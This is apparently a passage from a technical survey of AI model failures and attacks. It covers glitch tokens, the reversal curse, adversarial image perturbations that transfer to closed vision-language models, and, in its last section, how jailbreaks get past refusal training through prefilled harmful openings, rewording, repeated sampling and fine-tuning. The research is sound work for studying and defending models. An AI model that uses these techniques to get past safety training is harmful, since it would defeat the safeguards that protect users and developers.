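Not all of these are clearly bugs. Most people asked to draw a bat and a ball would also draw sports equipment, but the test counts this as a failure because the intended bat is the animal. The success rates also depend on a classifier's labels, and no human checked the pictures.

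### Real failures and the checker's mistakes

Human checks can change such results considerably. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, a search that uses several classifiers at once. In 40 trial runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed only 32.5% of the apparent failures. In the rest, the classifiers had missed an object that was in the picture. Adding a classifier trained only on the outlines of objects raised the share of real failures to 77.5%.

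SAGE builds a prompt word by word. A language model proposes possible next words, and SAGE uses gradients to identify which is most likely to make the object disappear. A prompt counts as a failure if more than 10 of 100 pictures generated from it are wrong. The search found such a prompt for Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 59.8% of attempts, by human judgment, compared with 6.4% for a simpler search using the same language model.

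Some of the failures were new to researchers, who had mostly studied prompts with several objects. The prompt "A photo of a cat and fish" usually worked, but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the pictures contained no cat. DeepFloyd, a generator that encodes prompts with T5, handled adjectives and relations between objects better, but SAGE still found failures for it in 52.1% of attempts. With action words such as "fighting", DeepFloyd more often drew all the objects but distorted them.

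Liu and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and searched for starting noise that led to a bad picture. For the prompt "a photo of a cat", some noise samples produced a distorted animal and others produced a natural-looking background with no cat. Statistical tests flagged only 12.7% of these samples as unusual for random noise. Nearby samples caused the same failure, so an ordinary user could also encounter it by chance. For five fragile categories, random noise led to an unrelated picture 2.7% of the time in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% in version 1.5 and 50.5% in GLIDE, an earlier generator.

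These failures recur, but no words describe the noise that causes them, so a developer cannot warn users about it. Users can generate another picture, but that won't help when the prompt is the problem. All of these generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, so a tester can check every token in it. Some tokens cause strange behaviour because they hardly ever appeared in the training text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace the problem to the way developers build vocabularies. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges tokens that often occur next to each other. Developers run it on a separate, smaller collection of text, so a username that is common there gets its own token even if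 it hardly occurs in the training text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user.

Merging tokens also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has tokens for both "TheNitromeFan" and "TheNitrome", but the shorter one rarely appears on its own because the longer one replaces it.

In many models, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text, apart from pulling all weights towards zero. A rare token's embedding therefore stays small. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by the size of their embeddings, or by how closely these resembled the embeddings of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%. A token failed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

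When researchers tested nearly the whole vocabulary of the open model OLMo, 191 of 49,575 tokens failed, and 175 of those were in the 2% shortlist. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary failed. A mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model seems to matter a great deal. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on other data, had 200 confirmed failures, while GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same data for both, had 10.

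Embedding size is only a clue, however. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, concluded from OpenAI's open-weight model that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. A reader replied that many factors affect embedding size. Prompting the model to repeat the token is a more direct test.

Some tokens still cause such errors in 2026 models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two versions of Gemma 4, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens. One model, asked about "fortawesome", described a game about building forts. When the prompt had a space after "fort", the model correctly described a library of icons.

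These percentages are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's. About a fifth of the failing tokens failed only the counting task, which is hard for language models anyway. Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 6.8% of its tokens, but the test required an exact copy, which is much stricter than Land and Bartolo's threshold of 1% probability. The results show that many tokens still cause errors, but not how many cause them because of too little training.

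Better vocabularies can partly prevent the problem. *MUTANT* (2025) describes a tokenizer that uses the last 10% of its vocabulary for sequences of several words instead of more word fragments. A small model trained with it had far fewer embeddings resembling those of unused tokens than a model with an ordinary tokenizer.

### Facts learned in one direction

A language model may learn that A is B but fail to answer "A" when asked who or what B is. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." The models then could not name the composer when asked who wrote it, and they gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

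The training loss may explain why the model fails to recall the name from the title. Training on a sentence that names Hawthorne before the title raises p(title | name) but does not directly reward a higher p(name | title). The model can easily draw the reverse conclusion when the sentence is in its prompt, so the failure is in how it stores facts, not in its ability to reason.

This bug is easy to test for automatically, because a program can reverse questions that a model answers correctly. Berglund and colleagues did this with celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Tom Cruise's mother, for example, appears in far fewer texts than he does, and most of those texts mention him first.

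Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 2025 after fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. For models released in 2026, the evidence is less direct. Developers still rely on next-token prediction, so a fact that appears in only one direction in the training data should remain hard to recall in the other. But a model may answer the reversed question correctly without having stored the fact in both directions. If it reasons before answering, it can list famous actors and recall each one's mother, and if it has a search engine, it can look up the name.

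### Repairs that move the bug

Once a bug has been described, developers can try to fix it by fine-tuning the model on examples that match the description. For the reversal curse, Lampinen and colleagues added restatements of the facts and inferences from them to the training data, and the model then answered reversed questions much better. This works for facts that a developer knows are important, but nobody can list every fact in advance.

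Fine-tuning can also replace one bug with another. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on thousands of pictures of flies on flowers. The classifier might learn to rely more on the insect's features, or it might learn that flowers indicate flies and start mislabeling bees. It would pass a test on flies alone in either case. Similarly, Song, Shi and Zhao found that training language models on solvable problems made them much less likely to refuse unsolvable ones.

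Tang and colleagues measured such side effects by testing the rest of the vocabulary after each repair of faulty tokens. The simplest repair deletes the merge rule that creates the token, so the model receives the token's parts instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed 37% of the faulty tokens but broke 10% of the normal ones. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, more tokens got worse (about 10,300) than improved (about 8,100). Many long tokens are built from shorter ones, so deleting the rule for the faulty token "rastructure", for example, also stopped the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure", which had worked well.

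Targeted fine-tuning did much less damage. GlitchCleaner, a method from 2026, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights that take effect mainly when a faulty token appears. Across the ten models, it repaired an average of 71% of the faulty tokens. In total, it repaired about 186,000 tokens and broke 713 normal ones. Repairs can therefore do fairly little damage when a program can recognize exactly which inputs need them, but "flies on flowers" doesn't define such an exact set of inputs.

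Tang and colleagues' own method replaces faulty tokens in the input without changing the model. For each faulty token, it searches for other tokens that spell the same text and that the model handles well. Substituting these fixed 85% of faulty tokens on average and broke no normal tokens, since inputs without a faulty token stay the same. The substitutions apply to only one version of a model, so a developer who fine-tunes the model has to repeat the search.

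## How small changes to an image mislead a model

A classifier that mistakes flies on flowers for bees fails on ordinary photographs. An attacker can instead alter a photograph that the model classifies correctly until the model gets it wrong, often in ways a person would not notice. Even the most robust image classifiers fail on many of these altered images, which are called adversarial examples.

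### Searching within a small distance

Let x be an image whose colour values run from 0 to 1, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the colour values, that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than ε. A common limit is ε = 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this allows a shift of up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range.

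In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and changes the image to minimise the model's loss for that answer. Targeted attacks are harder because only one of the many possible errors counts as a success.

The limit ε is a convenient substitute for "a person would not notice", but it does not match human vision exactly. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel can change pixels along a sharp edge from black to white, far more than ε allows, yet nobody would see the difference.

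### Why tiny changes add up

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the way linear models add up their inputs. A common input size for image networks is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose a model computes a score w · x + b and answers "cat" if the score is positive. The perturbation changes the score by w · δ. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker moves each value by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

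ε · Σ |wᵢ|

If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, this comes to 8/255 × 150,528 × 0.01, or about 47. Each value contributes only about 0.0003, but the contributions all have the same sign, so they add up.

Random noise shifts the model's score far less than a deliberately misleading pattern of the same strength. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.12. A model can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly but fail when the grain is replaced by a misleading pattern that is no stronger.

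Deep networks consist largely of linear operations and, although they are not linear overall, often behave almost linearly close to a given image. This explains why small changes can have large effects, but not why the networks learn weights that an attacker can exploit so easily. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an answer in 2019. They altered images so that a network assigned them to a wrong category, labelled them with that category, and trained a new network on the result. The training labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must have contained patterns that also help to predict the category in unaltered photographs, even though people cannot see them.

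For a network that is not linear, one step in the best direction is rarely enough. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, repeats a small step many times:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

At each step, the attack uses the gradient ∇L to move every pixel value by α in the direction that increases the loss. It then limits each value's total change from the original image to ε and keeps the colours within the valid range. It computes a new gradient after each step because the best direction changes as the image changes.

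### One encoder in many products

This attack requires the model's weights, which the developers of most commercial products keep secret. But many vision-language models use an existing image encoder such as CLIP, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can compute a perturbation on public encoders and send the altered image to a closed model. If the closed model's encoder has learned similar patterns, the perturbation may mislead it too. Researchers call this transfer and call the public models surrogates.

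An attack on an encoder also does not need to aim at a label. It can make the embedding of one picture resemble the embedding of another:

minimise Σₘ Dₘ(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x′)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x′ is the picture the attacker wants the model to see, the fₘ are several surrogate encoders, and Dₘ measures the distance between two sets of features. The language model then receives a numerical description of x′ and writes about that. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers uploaded an altered photograph of a pizza to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through their ordinary browser interfaces, and the chatbots described it in terms of elephants and their natural surroundings. When the source was a bird and the target was a pair of scissors, the descriptions only shifted towards something metallic or scissor-like.

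Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this type of attack on recent closed models in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. In their examples, the altered pictures still look like the originals, but commercial models asked to describe them describe the target instead. The attack worked better than earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models.

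Jia and colleagues' method shows what makes a perturbation transfer to other models. Earlier attacks mostly matched a single summary of each image, which loses detail. Jia and colleagues also match groups of image patches, and they give less weight to groups in one picture that have no good counterpart in the other. Forcing a match there could exploit a quirk of one surrogate model rather than a pattern other models share. For the same reason, they optimise over several encoders at once. They also vary the picture's brightness and colour balance during the search so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel values.

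*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports tests of an earlier version of this method on 1,000 pairs of source and target images. The earlier version succeeded 27.7% of the time on GPT-5.4, 34.7% on Gemini 3 Flash and 51.1% on Claude Opus 4.6. All three models reasoned before answering, so reasoning is not enough to stop such attacks. The paper's own attack did better on every closed model in the comparison.

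However, an attack that works on one model does not reliably work on another. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks on the small open model Granite-Vision-3.2-2B succeeded more than 45% of the time with larger perturbations, while Phi-3.5-Vision gave the attacker's answer only about 2% of the time at every perturbation size tested. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes weaker results on commercial models to a larger gap between the surrogate and target models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered images and their captions together and asked models whether the two matched. The small versions of GPT-5 resisted these attacks better than those of GPT-4.1.

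The success rate also depends heavily on what the attacker wants. *VisInject* (2026) measured separately whether a perturbation changed a model's answer and whether it made the model write a chosen phrase. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same attack changed 100% of the answers but made the model write the phrase in only 0.41% of cases. The attack by Jia and colleagues falls between these two goals. It makes a model describe the wrong picture, which is more useful to an attacker than nonsense, but the attacker still does not control the exact words.

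### Written words in a picture

An attacker can also mislead CLIP by attaching a handwritten word to an object. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI photographed a Granny Smith apple, which CLIP recognised with 85.6% confidence. They then stuck a paper label on it that read "iPod", and CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. They called this a typographic attack.

CLIP's training explains why a written label can mislead it. Words in a picture often appear in its caption too, as on book covers, shop signs and packaging. Reading them therefore helps CLIP find the right caption, and the loss does not distinguish between an object and its name on a piece of paper. Unlike a pixel perturbation, a label requires no gradients and still works after being printed and photographed, but anyone who looks at the picture can see it.

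Developers can weaken the effect by suppressing the part of the embedding that represents written text, as Joanna Materzyńska and colleagues did in 2022. This also makes the model worse at reading, which many applications need. A vision-language model that answers in sentences can instead report an apple with an "iPod" label. It still has to determine whether the label is accurate, and the label on a medicine bottle is usually better evidence of the contents than the bottle's shape.

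### Adversarial inputs to video models

The video benchmark of Potter and colleagues tests whether attacks on some models transfer to others. The researchers altered videos to mislead three open models that answer questions about video, changing each colour value by at most eight levels. They had access to the models' weights, and their attacks succeeded 84.8% to 94.0% of the time. They then tested 19 other models on 1,523 of the altered videos, each of which had changed an answer from one of the three models from correct to wrong.

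Accuracy fell by only 2.2 percentage points on average. It fell most on counting questions, where InternVL2.5-2B dropped from 81.1% to 63.0%. Within a model family, larger versions generally lost less. The three smallest InternVL2.5 models lost between 3.1 and 4.5 points overall, compared with 0.4 for the version with 78 billion weights. In Amazon's Nova family, however, Nova Pro lost slightly more than the smaller Nova Lite.

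These small losses don't contradict the results of Jia and colleagues. Potter and colleagues computed each perturbation on a single surrogate and aimed only to change its answer, whereas Jia and colleagues designed theirs to work across several encoders. A benchmark of ready-made adversarial examples measures how well a model resists those examples, but an attacker who prepares new ones for that model may do much better.

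For text-to-video generators, the altered input is the prompt. Potter and colleagues added short strings of meaningless characters to prompts, chosen so that an open generator left out or changed something the prompt had asked for. They ran three search methods on two generators, obtained nearly 14,000 pairs of original and altered prompts, and kept the 329 that worked best. On seven other generators, the prompts from the gradient-based search lowered accuracy by an average of 5.0 points, while those from the other two searches did not lower it on average.

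CogVideoX-5B lost the most, 7.0 points, probably because one of the surrogates was its smaller sibling, CogVideoX-2B. Luma, Pika and Nova Reel lost nothing overall. Potter and colleagues note that a generator that rewrites or shortens prompts before using them may destroy the added characters, so preprocessing may partly explain these products' resistance. Some of the differences are also probably due to chance, since Nova Reel's accuracy on counting prompts rose by 23.2 points with the added characters.

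Potter and colleagues conclude that video generators are more susceptible than models that answer questions about video. This was true for the gradient-based prompts, but both groups lost an average of 2.2 points across all the altered inputs.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to attack the model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed this in 2017 as a min-max problem:

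minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attacker's goal of raising the loss, and the outer minimum represents ordinary training of the weights θ. For each batch of images, the training program runs several steps of projected gradient descent to find perturbations that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

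For the linear classifier above, the inner maximum has an exact solution, in which the attacker lowers the correct score by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. Adversarial training therefore penalises models that spread their decision over many small weights and favours signals too strong for the attacker to reverse.

Making a classifier withstand small changes to images can reduce its accuracy on unaltered ones. A simplified version of an example by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues shows why. Suppose a classifier has to separate cats from dogs using one strong feature and 1,000 weak ones. The strong feature is 1 or −1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Each weak feature averages 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 1,000 gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature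 by 0.03 can move that average for cats from 0.01 to −0.02, making a classifier that relies on it almost always wrong. The same shift is too small to turn the strong feature from 1 to −1, so the best classifier under attack relies on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 90%.

The model tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, show how much accuracy models lose in practice. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried on each image. The newest models in these tables date from 2024.

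| Model and training | Test | Largest change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, best robust accuracy | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | ImageNet | 4/255 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | ImageNet | 4/255 | 76.52% | 0% |
| WideResNet-94-16, best robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |

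The fairest comparison is between the two versions of ResNet-50, because they share a design. Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on clean images by 12.5 points, and the attacks still succeeded on almost two thirds of all test images. The lower accuracy on clean images affects every user, even if no one attacks the model.

More training data can reduce this trade-off. The leaderboard includes several versions of another network, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10. A 2020 version trained without additional data had a clean accuracy of 85.29% and a robust accuracy of 57.14%. A 2023 version, whose developers added images from a diffusion model, reached 93.25% and 70.69%. However, CIFAR-10 has only ten categories of very small pictures, so it may be unusually easy to supplement with generated ones.

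Overall progress has been slower. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* reported a best robust accuracy of 65.87% on CIFAR-10. The best entry from 2024 scored 73.71%. Madry and colleagues' original model scored 44.04% on the same test, and several other published defences scored close to zero.

Such figures depend on the attack. In one example from Croce and colleagues, a model correctly classified 58% of 50 images under a simple projected gradient attack, and 52% under two stronger attacks. To make comparisons fairer, *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which evaluators design for a particular defence. The published values are upper estimates of robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower them.

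### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Adversarial training from scratch would be very expensive for a foundation model with hundreds of millions of training images. Developers can instead fine-tune a trained CLIP encoder on perturbed images. Chengzhi Mao and colleagues did this in 2022 with labelled images. For each image, they searched for the perturbation that moved its embedding furthest from the embedding of its category's caption, then trained the encoder to bring the two back together. However, fine-tuning on one set of categories can damage what CLIP has learned about others.

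Christian Schlarmann and colleagues avoided labels altogether in 2024. Their training objective was

minimise over φ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

where φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the new one. The new encoder learns to give an attacked picture the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean picture. Since the embeddings keep their meaning, a developer can replace the old encoder with the new one and leave the language model unchanged. In experiments with the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, the replacement blocked most targeted attacks of the size used in training.

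Because many products reuse the same encoder, repairing it can protect many of them, just as one perturbation can affect many. But Schlarmann and colleagues trained for perturbations of 2/255 or 4/255, and a larger one can still succeed. The new encoder also loses some accuracy on clean pictures, and it offers no particular protection against a paper label, which changes the pixels by far more than a few colour levels.

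### Purification with a diffusion model

The classifier does not need retraining if a separate program can clean the image first. In 2022, Weili Nie and colleagues proposed using a diffusion model for this. The system adds random noise to the suspicious picture up to some step t, as in the training of an image generator. It then runs the denoising process from that step to produce a clean picture for the classifier. Because the diffusion model has learned what natural images look like, it tends to replace the fine detail with ordinary detail and leave out the attacker's pattern. If t is too small, the perturbation survives, and if t is too large, the diffusion model may change what the picture shows, such as the breed of a dog.

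Noise alone does not cancel the perturbation. For the linear classifier above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the largest pixel change, would typically shift the score by about 1, while the attacker shifts it by 47. The noisy picture still contains the perturbation, which the denoiser must treat as noise in order to remove. An attacker who knows about the denoiser can look for a pattern that it keeps.

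Purification is also hard to evaluate. Each run uses new random noise and many denoising steps, which makes useful gradients difficult to compute, and a weak attack makes a defence look strong. In 2023, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim attacked such systems with better gradient approximations, averaged over repeated runs, and found considerably lower robust accuracy than the original tests had. *RobustBench* excludes defences that use randomness from its leaderboard because, according to Croce and colleagues, they often hinder gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust, except where a proof supports them.

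Purification works with an existing classifier and is not tied to one type of perturbation. But it slows every prediction, because a large generator has to process the image first, often many times.

### Randomised smoothing

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published a proof of this kind in 2019 for a method called randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer:

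g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half. Then no perturbation with a total length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

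The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced these votes. A perturbation of length r moves the centre of the noise by r, and the probability of the winning class falls the most if the classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to that movement. Even then it remains at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce the 90% to 61%, which is still a majority, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%. The argument makes no assumptions about how f works, so it applies to a network of any size and holds against any future attack.

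The guarantee is smaller than it may seem because it limits the length of the whole perturbation, √(Σδᵢ²), not the change to each value. A perturbation that moves all 150,528 values by 8/255 has a length of about 12. A length of 0.64 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by only 0.0017, less than half of one colour level. With the same length, an attacker could instead move about 417 of the values by 8/255.

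More noise can shrink the radius. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the winning share from 90% to 70%, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.52. Developers therefore train the classifier on noisy images or remove the noise before classifying them. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues combined smoothing with a diffusion model, which removed the noise, and an ordinary classifier. They guaranteed correct answers for 71% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method.

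The system also has to estimate p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which gave a guarantee with 99.9% confidence. Running a model on that many copies is far too slow for most products. The method needs a fixed list of answers to vote on. A vision-language model could use it for a yes-or-no question about a picture, but voting on free descriptions is difficult because two descriptions of the same scene rarely match word for word.

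### Are small perturbations a toy problem?

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that research on tiny perturbations no longer reflected what real attackers do. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, recolour it or add a border, without keeping every pixel within 3% of an original. An attacker can also make a car miss a stop sign by knocking the sign over. The limit ε is popular because it simplifies the mathematics, but a defence that works within it may do nothing against these attacks.

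Tests on ordinary image damage support part of this criticism. On CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues found that a classifier with standard training was 74.4% accurate, while three with adversarial training were between 22.0% and 38.8% accurate. Dong Yin and colleagues had explained in 2019 that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail but more dependent on the coarse patterns of light and dark that fog disturbs. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across many kinds of damage, including noise and blur. In the leaderboard's ImageNet test of such damage, however, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 scored 36.09%, compared with 39.48% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

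Robustness to small changes is necessary for robustness to larger ones. An attacker who may crop, recolour and write on a picture may also change each pixel slightly, and so can do everything that an attacker limited to slight pixel changes can do. A model's accuracy against the stronger attacker can therefore never exceed its accuracy against the weaker one. A classifier with a robust accuracy of 59.68% against pixel changes of up to 4/255 can score at most 59.68% against the stronger attacker, and one with a robust accuracy of 0% will also score 0%.

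This argument is sound, but it supports less than researchers sometimes claim. It establishes that robust accuracy is an upper limit on security, but raising that limit does not by itself make a model more secure, as the fog test shows. Tests with small perturbations can therefore refute a claim that a model is secure, but they provide little evidence for one.

With vision-language models, keeping the change to an image small also has a practical purpose, which it lacked for filters and stop signs. When a person takes a picture from a web page and asks a chatbot about it, the attacker has to deceive the model without alerting the person, who sees the same picture. The person would notice a label that says "iPod" but not a change of a few colour levels. Given Jia and colleagues' results on closed models, this is the strongest reason to keep working on defences against small changes, although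 a defence for such products would also have to withstand visible tricks.

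## Why refusals, filters and instructions fail under attack

A jailbreak usually makes a model do something it is already capable of doing, unlike an adversarial image, which causes it to make a mistake. Refusal training leaves the dangerous information in the weights, and its examples cannot cover every way of wording a request.

Prompt injection exploits a different fault, which is that models receive trusted instructions and untrusted material in one sequence of tokens. The victim is often the user, who is normally the attacker in a jailbreak.

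### Kinds of attack

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into seven kinds. Some use a model's probabilities or gradients to search for text that makes a harmful answer more likely. Some rearrange or respell a request but leave its meaning recoverable. Some use a second language model to write and revise the request. Some spread the request over several turns, so that no single message looks dangerous. Some rely on persuasion or a fictional setting. Some exploit a weakness of a particular model, such as limited safety training in a less common language. The rest are variants of a complete prompt that has worked before.

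Xu and colleagues tried 13 attacks on ten models. The average success rate was 59.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, compared with 23.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.8% for o1-mini. They describe a leap in robustness among recent models, but Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, averaged 61.8%. Success rates also varied widely between attacks. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an automated search succeeded on 5% of requests, compared with 95% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but an attack that disguises the request as another task succeeded on 79.5%.

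### Helpfulness and the reach of safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the prompt can include a harmless-looking formatting instruction that rules out the usual wording of a refusal.

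To check that the conflict caused the harmful answers, the researchers changed only the added instructions in the prompt. GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers when the instruction no longer made a refusal awkward. When they reversed a set of rules about wording, none of the test requests produced a harmful answer.

The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes almost every language, format and encoding found on the web, whereas safety training uses a much smaller set of mostly ordinary requests. A model can therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. Attacks based on the two explanations succeeded on over 96% of the test requests to models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 that the researchers adapted from the developers' own safety tests.

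Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would not solve either problem, because scale does not remove the conflict between objectives and a more capable model understands more forms of a request that its safety training may have missed. Later results support the second part of this prediction. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote known harmful requests in unfamiliar styles without changing their aim. Across 31 models, the attack success rate rose from 3.84% for the original requests to about 55% for the rewritten ones. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate on rewritten requests, 16.73%, while several other developers' models exceeded 65%. The rewritten prompts also gave the model a demanding secondary task, so the experiment does not separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of competing objectives.

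Differences between developers suggest that such a large gap is avoidable. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, tested 22 models with and without five kinds of jailbreak. Llama models seemed safe when asked directly, but their rate of harmful answers rose at least several-fold under attack. Claude models remained resistant, and in some cases the attacks lowered their rate of harmful answers.

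The two explanations have limited predictive value because almost any successful jailbreak can be fitted to one of them afterwards. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and considers the specific reasons for failure insufficiently understood. Predicting a new weakness is a better test. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) did this by combining techniques that a model resisted separately, expecting the combination to fall outside its safety training. It reports that the results support mismatched generalisation.

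### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two small open models on 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers then made the pretrained versions of both models, which had no safety training, start every reply with a short apology. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining had already taught the models that a refusal usually follows an apology, so a model can pass ordinary tests even if safety training has changed only the start of its replies.

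To find out whether it does so, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model π with its pretrained version π₀ at every position k of a harmful answer y to a request x:

Dₖ = KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

The safety-trained and pretrained models differed greatly in the first few tokens and only slightly after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the pretrained one would have. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

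The training loss helps to explain this. If the pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%, the loss on that word is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. After the opening apology, it may give the next word a probability of 90%, for a loss of only 0.1. Almost all the training signal then comes from the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves under certain assumptions that training concentrates on the early tokens, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the pattern to a weak training signal at later positions.

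The training examples make the problem worse because people do not naturally write replies that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is not penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

This weakness makes several attacks easier. An attacker searching for an effective string only needs one that makes a cooperative opening likely, because the rest of the answer tends to follow. Repeated sampling can also work, since a model that almost always opens with a refusal will occasionally open differently.

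An attacker who can fine-tune a model needs very little data to weaken its refusals. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The training changed the first few tokens of the model's answers the most.

A model may still represent the harm internally while writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's reply partway through an answer and examined the activations at those tokens. The activations separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly later in the answer. A model can thus have a usable signal of harm and not act on it, as with the confidence signals discussed earlier.

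Qi and colleagues measured this effect in models with about 7 billion weights, released in 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but it cites the 2024 paper for this, so the evidence about the newest commercial models is weaker. The effect also cannot explain every jailbreak, because some disguise a request so that the model does not detect the harm and therefore does not begin with a refusal.

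### Instructions and data in one stream

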